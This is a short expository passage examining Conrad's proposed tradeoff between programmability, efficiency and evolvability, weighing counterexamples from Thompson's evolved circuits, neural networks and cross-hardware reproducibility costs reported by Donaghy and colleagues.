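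The conflict with evolvability is less certain. According to Langdon's notes, Conrad's discussion of evolution seems to use the wrong mutation rates and to ignore duplicated genes and mutations that have no effect. Thompson suspected that such mutations had shaped his own circuit. Neural networks also seem to be a counterexample, since developers train them successfully on fully programmable machines. Conrad's supporters could answer that these networks are less efficient as a result, because a programmable machine has to simulate each connection with many digital operations. But without a common scale for the three properties, they could give this answer to almost any counterexample, which makes the principle hard to test.

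The measured loss in performance from making a system work across different hardware also varies too much to summarize in a single figure. Donaghy and colleagues gave up most of their training speed to get identical results on different machines, while Thompson and Layzell's later discriminator lost almost no accuracy from having to work on four chips.
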